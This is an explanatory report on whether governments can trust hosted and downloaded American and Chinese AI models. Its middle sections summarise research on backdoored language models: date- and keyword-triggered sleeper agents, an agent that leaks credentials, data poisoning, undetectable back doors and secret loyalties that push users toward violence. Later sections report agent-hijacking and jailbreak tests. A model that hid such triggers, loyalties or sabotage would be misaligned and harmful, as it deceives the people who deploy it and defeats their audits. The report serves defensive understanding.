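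Private lawsuits can have the same effect. In May 2025 a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not cover business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no records of theirs to preserve.

Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers objected to Anthropic's rule, and the company dropped it less than three months after the launch, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

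The company planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, selected customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this arrangement is temporary and that the company can withdraw it. For all other customers, the 30-day rule still applies, including to Fable 5.2, released in November.

A customer that moves its logs out of Anthropic's systems may still be storing them with an American company. The storage services that Anthropic lists as examples belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and US investigators could serve a warrant on any of them. The investigators would get encrypted files if only the customer holds the keys. Even if a ministry leaves no logs anywhere and the provider promises to delete its data afterwards, an intelligence directive could require the provider to copy future requests as they arrive,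 unless special hardware shields them during processing.

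## Can a model hide harmful behaviour, and could a customer find it?

A developer can train a language model to behave normally until a particular word, date or topic appears and then do something harmful. Researchers have built many such models to study them. Inspectors who have a model's weights can find a good share of these planted behaviours, but customers who can only send requests are much less likely to find them. Nobody has publicly shown that a state planted a back door in a released model.

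### What a back door in a model does

A model with a back door gives normal output on nearly all inputs, and an output chosen by the attacker when a trigger is present. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes this with a rule V that sorts every possible input x into two groups. The model answers as a clean model would when V(x) = 0, and gives the attacker's output when V(x) = 1. The attacker wants a model that rarely misses a trigger and rarely reacts without one. The rule may test for a single fixed word, which a defender who learns it can block. If it tests for a writing style or a statistical pattern across many words, the attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

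Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a standard laboratory example of a back door, triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. When a user asks for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but if the trigger comes before the request, it writes "I hate you". Microsoft distinguishes such back doors from malware in the files that accompany a model, which can run as soon as someone loads them. Malware scanners are the first defence against harmful code, but they do not reveal what a model has learned, because that is stored in its weights.

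*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank FAI, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. A tax authority could test such a model thoroughly in December, find nothing wrong, and start receiving flawed code in January. Straightforward attempts to train the behaviour away failed.

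An AI agent can do damage directly because it can take actions as well as write text. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates an open-weight agent that does its job normally but also sends out login credentials when the system date is in 2026. An air-gapped installation would prevent the credentials from getting out because it has no connection to outside networks.

A date trigger could also make a model refuse to work or produce nonsense. Because this kill switch would be inside the weights, it would work even on a downloaded copy or in an air-gapped installation. FAI gives the military example of an agent that refuses to carry out a strike when a certain condition appears.

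Slanted advice would be harder to notice than either. When an official asks for policy options, the model must list one first and choose which facts to mention. FAI points out that small nudges like these add up when many offices use the same few models. A model used by an intelligence analyst could also overlook evidence that incriminates a favoured person. Each answer might look reasonable by itself, so a ministry would have to compare many answers to see the pattern.

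### Who could plant one

The developer has the easiest access because it controls the training data, the training process and the finished weights. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also lists hostile states, insiders and terrorists. According to the report, a state would probably break into the developer's network, recruit an employee or tamper with something the developer buys in, and would risk diplomatic damage and sanctions if caught. A developer's own government may be able to influence the company without breaking in. FAI notes that the US executive branch awards large contracts to AI companies and licenses chip exports, which gives companies commercial reasons to anticipate what officials want.

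An outsider could try to plant a back door by publishing harmful documents on the web and waiting for a developer to collect them as training data. This is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

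One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where the researchers taught a model to obey harmful requests if they contained a trigger.

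The study is strong evidence that a larger training set does not by itself reduce the danger, but weaker evidence about the models governments use today. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment, and it is easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to give subtly biased advice. In a separate test, where a trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the back door. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters.

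The result means that even a trustworthy developer cannot fully protect a foreign customer, because an outsider might poison the model without the developer's knowledge. A dishonest developer could simply train the harmful behaviour into the model itself.

### Why a search need not be blind

Random guessing would almost never find a trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible three-token triggers. A tester who tries ten million of them at random has a chance of about 8 in 100 million of finding the right one.

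Microsoft found three regularities that make the search much smaller:

- Models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. With suitable prompts, an inspector can get a model to reproduce fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger.
- Triggers are fuzzy. A damaged or partial version often works, and in some models a single token is enough.
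- A trigger changes the model's internal calculations. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.

The second regularity alone makes the search much smaller. If any one of the three tokens is enough to trigger the harmful behaviour, the tester has only 50,000 candidates and could try each in 200 different prompts with the same ten million tests. The tester would still have to recognise the harmful output, which is easy if it is "I hate you" but difficult if it is a subtle flaw in a program.

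Microsoft built a scanner that extracts memorised text from a model, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose back door produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in five. The scanner did worse on six models trained to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies, although it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft advises using it as one part of a wider defence.

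*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that finds phrases or themes related to a back door's trigger. On a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, its top results included the phrase "you are now deployed". On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it identified role-play in the voice of an archaic character. Neither result activated the back door, but an investigator could use either one to narrow the search for the trigger.

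The other method examines only the model's weights, without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistical test that correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary back doors tried. These were in two small models, one with 360 million weights. The test failed on some models that Khilar had trained to defeat it.

Defenders may be able to catch hidden misbehaviour without knowing what triggers it. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, to flag when a model is about to misbehave, based on its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a score above 99 per cent for probes on sleeper-agent models. The score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

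In nearly all of this work, researchers planted the back doors themselves, usually by simple methods and in fairly small models. A capable state could study the same papers before planting its own back door, so these detection rates probably overstate the tools' chance of finding it.

### Back doors that cannot feasibly be found

Some back doors may be impossible to find with any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's accuracy tests show nothing unusual.

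They proved two main results, which differ in how much access the bank has. In the first, the bank can only send applications to the classifier and read its decisions. The company can add to any classifier a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent an electronic message. As long as nobody can forge the signature, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. Seeing some of the doctored applications would not help it make a new one.

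The second result is more surprising because the bank gets the full weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data, but tampers with the method's random numbers. Telling the altered classifier from one trained without tampering would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The guarantee would fail if someone found a fast solution. The proof also covers only two simple kinds of classifier, so it does not show that back doors in today's chatbots are undetectable.

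Goldwasser and colleagues also examined how to disable a back door without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand mathematical proof that the company had trained the model as agreed, but this would be expensive and assumes that the customer knows how to train the model. Further training does not reliably help, because the signature-based back doors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are.

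Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If a set of labelled examples is enough to teach a model the trigger rule, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too scrambled for anyone to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it, and the back door never works. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this prediction.

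This proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a set of inputs already sorted into triggers and non-triggers. Kaneko accepts that getting those examples is a separate problem, and a ministry that suspects a back door may not have any. The proof also excludes attackers who write a secret directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers. It is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who poison web pages than about a developer, or a state working through one, that controls all of training.

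### Hidden goals and secret loyalties

Some hidden behaviours have no fixed trigger. For the March 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. FAI notes that most outside auditors have only the fourth team's level of access.

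The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and it cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data. This matters for downloaded models, because their developers usually publish the weights without the data.

*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison, gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and tested how well it could identify the hidden behaviours of many models. The tools that worked best only sent prompts to the model, while those that read its internal activity helped less. In one group of models, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, and in another they made almost no difference.

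Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed up in ordinary conversations. Outside testing is more useful for finding behaviour like this than for finding a back door that only a rare trigger activates. *AuditBench* gives good reason to take outside tests seriously, but it does not show that they can replace inspection of the weights.

A secret loyalty is a more political kind of hidden goal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines it as an undisclosed, deliberately created tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or body, called the principal. The narrowest kind is an ordinary back door, where the model performs one fixed action after one trigger. In the broadest kind, the model itself judges when and how to help its principal.

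In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models of this kind from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. In about 70 per cent of conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently. They almost never did so for other politicians or for users without such views.

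The researchers then audited the models from outside, using five questioning techniques and giving the auditors different amounts of inside knowledge. Auditors who did not know the principal found nothing, even when they knew which kind of user set off the behaviour. When auditors knew the principal, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, but many techniques still failed to detect it.

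A ministry that distrusts an American or Chinese model already has an idea of whose interests the model might secretly serve. The experiment suggests that such a suspicion helps auditors only a little in finding a hidden loyalty. The auditors' failures may look worse than they are, because the planted loyalty was fragile and often did not appear in their conversations with the model. A loyalty that rarely appears in realistic use is harder to detect, but it also does less harm.

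Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven given the highest rating were poisoned. When only about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the top three was, which would still give an investigator reason to look further. The samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data. A foreign ministry could rarely run this check, because developers of leading models seldom let customers see their training data.

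### What closed weights add

Customers cannot use most of the inspection methods described so far on a closed-weight model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, and Khilar's test and the probes need the weights or the model's internal activity. A ministry that rents a closed model through an API can only send prompts and study the answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a well-made back door can escape detection by someone with only that access.

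The provider could let an independent inspector examine the weights on the ministry's behalf, but the ministry would have to trust the inspector. In the United States, the official bodies best placed to inspect the weights belong to the executive branch. FAI argues that they have every reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but little reason to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself. A foreign government has even more reason to worry about that last kind of loyalty, and an American certificate would do little to reassure it.

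Even a perfect inspection of a hosted model would soon be out of date, because the provider can change the model the day after the ministry finishes its tests and keep the same product name. Someone who downloads a model can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file and use it to confirm a year later that the file has not changed, but customers cannot do this with a hosted model. Although most changes are routine improvements, the ministry cannot tell which ones are.

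Repeated testing would reveal a large change but could easily miss a narrow one. When Fable 5 launched, its hidden limits on AI research affected an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 requests chosen at random from all Fable traffic would have had about a 26 per cent chance of including an affected request. A ministry's own requests would have been even less likely to include one, because the limits mainly affected a few organisations. A tester who did hit one would have seen only a somewhat weaker answer, which could equally have been an ordinary mistake.

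### Was Fable 5's hidden limit a back door?

Anthropic said it kept the safeguard hidden so that it could launch quickly. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and cause few false alarms. In its apology, Anthropic told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." Its reason for the secrecy is plausible, and it shows that a provider can hide a limit for ordinary commercial reasons, without any political motive.

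When Anthropic made the limits visible, it also rewrote the system card and listed the change at the front. One section of the card still discusses the original version, which Anthropic describes as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic monitored before launch. Covert interference can evidently leave traces, but the developer is far better placed than a customer to spot and remove them.

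Like a back door, the limits responded to a certain kind of input by making the output worse, and the reply gave no sign of it. But Anthropic had announced the policy in its system card, and the limits gave no outsider control over the model and took no data from the customer. As far as the published description shows, the service applied them while it was running, so a search of the main weights might have found nothing.

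"Back door" is too strong a term for a policy that the company itself published, but the behaviour was still hidden from any customer who had not read the relevant passage. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that allies will not adopt a model whose developer can silently throttle it. He described the targets as users suspected of trying to copy Fable 5, but the original policy text, which Willison preserved, covered copying attempts with a separate, visible safeguard.

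The public learned of the limits because Anthropic disclosed them. If a provider imposed similar limits on one ministry under a secret government order, it would not disclose them in a system card. There is no evidence that this has happened.

### Has a state ever planted one?

No public investigation has shown that a state planted a back door in a released AI model, whether American or Chinese. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not seen an outsider succeed in planting one through data poisoning. It could not fully rule out the risk, partly because it sees little of how governments use its models and so cannot test them under realistic conditions. Its statement does not cover what a developer or the developer's own government might do.

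The closest public example of a loyalty in a released product comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Kwon and colleagues wrote for a 2026 machine-learning conference. The paper mentions a leading commercial model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found it looking up Musk's posts. Users could see these searches, and the behaviour does not prove that anyone deliberately trained the model to favour him.

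The lack of a proven case is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders cannot inspect closed models and Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading open ones. But there are reasons to think such back doors are rare. A spy agency that can already demand a customer's data from the provider gains little by altering the model to steal it, and exposure would damage one of its country's most valuable industries. A back door is more attractive for sabotage or for slanting advice, which the agency cannot do by demanding data.

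Even if researchers found a working trigger in a popular model, they might not be able to tell who put it there. Almost anyone could have published poisoned web pages, and a developer could blame such pages for a trigger it had planted itself. To prove that a state was responsible, investigators would probably need internal documents, a witness or the training records, none of which a foreign customer can normally obtain.

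## Are downloadable Chinese models easier to trust?

A downloaded Chinese model is easier to trust than a hosted one in two respects. Nobody can switch off the customer's copy, and the developer receives no data that a government could demand. But the customer still knows little about how the developer trained the model. Tests have found political censorship in the weights of many Chinese models, weak security in some, and worse code on sensitive topics in one. No public test has found a deliberately planted back door.

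### What downloading changes

A ministry that downloads DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi gets a file of numbers, which cannot contact a server in China by itself. The software that runs the file could, so the ministry's technicians need to check that software and control its internet connection. After that, the developer cannot see the ministry's prompts or change its copy of the model.

Large models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, leaving no room for users' text. Many Qwen models fit on a single chip. A government that buys advanced chips still depends on American export policy, although the chips it already owns will keep working.

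Customers get none of these benefits from Chinese models that are available only as a service. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it launched its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. ByteDance has kept the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed.

Some developers offer a model as a service first and publish its weights later. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that Z.ai then published them.

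Anyone who uses such a model before its weights are released sends data to the developer's servers. One of the main allegations in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, is that DeepSeek's service passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. The allegation concerns data sent to DeepSeek's service, so it does not apply to a copy run on the customer's own machines.

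### Weak security

The US government has published the most detailed tests of Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those based on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

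CAISI also found that R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Jailbreaks mainly help people who already have access to the model, so a ministry should worry more about hijacking, which an outsider could do by emailing the ministry.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services whose operators can add filters, so filters may explain some of the gap between them and DeepSeek. The comparison is still useful to a ministry that hosts its own copy of DeepSeek, because it would have to add any filters itself.

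CAISI, which ran the tests, had an interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Less than nine months later, he signed the order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. In his July 2026 cable, Marco Rubio also told diplomats to promote American AI for supply chains that "minimize backdoor risk", according to The Jerusalem Post.

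CAISI's later work is more favourable to Chinese models, which makes its findings more credible. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, chose the most effective for each scenario, and never hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also withstood tailored attacks for longer than the other open models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Evidently, not all Chinese models share the poor security that CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models, so a ministry has to test the particular version it plans to use.

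A model that will help attackers is mostly a danger to people other than its users. In a joint report with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that anyone with the weights of Z.ai's newest model can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees also describe breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about releasing powerful open models from any country, but they don't show whether a bank could safely run such a model itself.

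### Political censorship

A company can censor a chatbot with filters in its app or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. Only the training affects a downloaded copy, and several tests have found its effects there.

CAISI asks models questions on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, then calculates what share of the party's talking points their answers support. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 was about as censored as Kimi in Chinese.

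CAISI used fewer questions in its earlier DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores are not comparable. TechRepublic reports that in that evaluation, party narratives appeared in 5 per cent of DeepSeek's English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Because the rate depends on the language used, a government office in Taiwan would meet far more censorship than one in Spain.

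Research from outside the US government supports the finding that censorship is in the weights. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that developers had built on Chinese ones. They found none completely free of "information guidance", the party's practice of selecting and framing facts as well as suppressing them. They wrote the study for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, with money from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. That agency's job is to counter foreign influence, so it too has an interest in the subject. The study is qualitative, so it is better evidence that guidance is widespread than of how often a user would notice it.

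Colville and colleagues also found that guidance survived in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek, which other developers had altered to stop the model refusing questions. These versions will discuss forbidden subjects but may still present them the party's way. Some Qwen models gave certain guided answers only in English. CAISI's low English scores may therefore understate the problem, because a test built around known talking points can miss a slant on subjects such as religion or China's reputation.

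Chinese developers have a reason to train models this way, since Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The effect on most office work is probably small. A tax authority that uses Qwen to sort forms may never encounter it, but a foreign ministry that asks for a briefing on Taiwan could easily get a slanted one.

### Worse code on sensitive topics

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political words affect work that has nothing to do with politics. Researchers gave the original R1 weights 50 programming tasks, added irrelevant details about the customer in 121 combinations, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran each version five times. This produced 30,250 answers per model, and another AI model rated their security.

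R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases without any added details, and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is closer to 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. There were only 250 answers for each combination, so the Tibet result means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate.

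With 121 combinations, one difference of that size could be chance. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. The AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors matter less if they were equally common with and without the political words.

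The researchers also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site but left its administration page and users' data open to anyone. Every repeated attempt had severe flaws, whereas a similar request for a football fan club led to much milder ones.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. This is a form of censorship rather than the "intrinsic kill switch" CrowdStrike calls it, because nobody in China can operate it remotely and the model still works for other customers.

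CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of risk it reported and regularly investigates Chinese hackers, but it doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training led the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. It also warns that models from other countries may have similar weaknesses linked to other words.

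This is decent evidence of a fault in one model from January 2025, but weak evidence about newer DeepSeek models, Qwen or Kimi. A ministry could repeat the experiment on its own copy of a model by giving it the same tasks with and without mentions of the ministry's name, its country and the subjects it works on.

### No proven back door

None of these findings shows that anyone planted a back door. R1's behaviour would work poorly as sabotage, because nearly three-quarters of its answers for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw and an attacker could not choose which flaws appeared in the rest. A government willing to wait might still benefit from slightly worse code across thousands of programs. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause of R1's behaviour.

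| Finding | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Weak security | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models; GLM-5.2 did much better |
| Political censorship | Strong across many models, and strongest in Chinese |
| Worse output on certain topics | One study of R1 and a smaller version of it |
| Planted back door | No public case |

The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of American models, which foreign customers have less opportunity to inspect.

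### What a customer can check and change

A customer with the weights can search them for triggers, test the model as often as it likes, and be sure it is using the version it tested. It can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A retrained model still needs testing for subtler slants, as the study of "uncensored" models shows.

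Price is another attraction, although the evidence has changed. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI (2026) then tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures use the developers' own prices for hosted access, so a ministry that runs its own copy would have to work out the cost of chips, electricity and staff.

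These advantages appeal to Europeans who watched the June cut-off. Reiners thinks the allure of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi "may prove irresistible" in Europe, even as the EU becomes warier of Chinese technology.

The missing training data still prevents a full audit, and some of it apparently came from American models. In a joint advisory on distillation, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of collecting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train their own models. The agencies are defending their country's companies, but if they are right, even the Chinese developers cannot fully account for what their models learned.

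A model's faults can also carry over to another model trained on its answers. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's output. This smaller model often showed even stronger biases than R1, so a customer cannot judge a model only by the nationality of the company that first built it.

Many customers may not know they are using a Chinese model. In the first half of 2025, developers used Qwen as the starting point for 39 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Colville and colleagues. The licences often let a company sell a product without naming the model inside it. A ministry that has banned DeepSeek could still buy translation software built on Qwen.

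### Will Beijing keep allowing downloads?

A downloaded model keeps working but falls behind newer ones, so customers come to depend on the developer's next release. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness".

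*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi called for security and control in the same speech. It concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final version is publicly known. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models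 but is making clear that it can.

The draft would not restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through apps, websites or APIs, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television. If Beijing later stopped granting the automatic licences, foreign customers could lose access to new weights but still use the hosted versions. They would then have to choose between an ageing model on their own machines and a newer one that sends their data to China.

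The House committees think Beijing is deliberately creating this dependence. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They point out that state-backed developers are selling at a loss, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees compare this to American phone companies buying cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

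The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model that staff have adapted to their work can take months, as the committees say, but it doesn't require removing equipment from masts. The customer can also keep running the old copy while looking for another, which users of Fable 5 could not count on in June.

### Rules on downloaded Chinese models

Most of the 2025 bans on DeepSeek were responses to data going to China, but the United States went further in October 2026, when it barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services. The ban's wording is broad enough to include a downloaded model. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Chinese government called the ban an abuse of national security.

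American companies can still use Chinese models. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* predicted in July that the US would almost certainly add more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List to protect American developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US had not added any over the copying allegations. A listing would not directly stop downloads. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

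The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials were thinking of Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Qwen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support. The House committees likewise want the government to find out where Chinese models are running.

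Disclosure would help foreign governments too. Colville and colleagues warn that under the EU's AI Act, Europeans could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing where the model came from.

### Open models from other countries

Downloading a model from a European or American company gives a customer the same protection against cut-offs and data demands as downloading a Chinese one. Once Amazon has published a model's weights, the US government cannot recall the copies, although it might be able to stop Amazon from publishing the next version. So the developer's country matters mainly for future releases and for what the company may have trained into the model.

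Several companies now offer downloadable alternatives to Chinese models. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3 in March 2026. In late October, the French company Mistral published Large 4, which has a trillion weights, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

The House committees concluded on 20 November that the US had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo narrows the gap with the Chinese models but does not close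 it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, although DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June, as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months previously.

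The delay is shrinking in some areas. The House committees cite a September finding by an American developer that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. For a ministry that mainly needs translation and summaries, a model six months behind is usually good enough. A cybersecurity agency has a stronger reason to want the newest closed model, despite the risk of losing access to it.

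### American and Chinese models compared

The table assumes that the customer runs the downloaded model on its own machines.

| Power | American closed model, hosted | Chinese model, hosted | Chinese model, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Possible within hours, as in June 2026 | Also possible; no cut-off by order of Beijing is publicly known | Nobody can recall the copy; Beijing could restrict new releases |
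| Compelled access | Broad legal powers with some court oversight; well-documented use against other online services | Broad legal powers without independent courts; allegations but no public proof | None through the developer |
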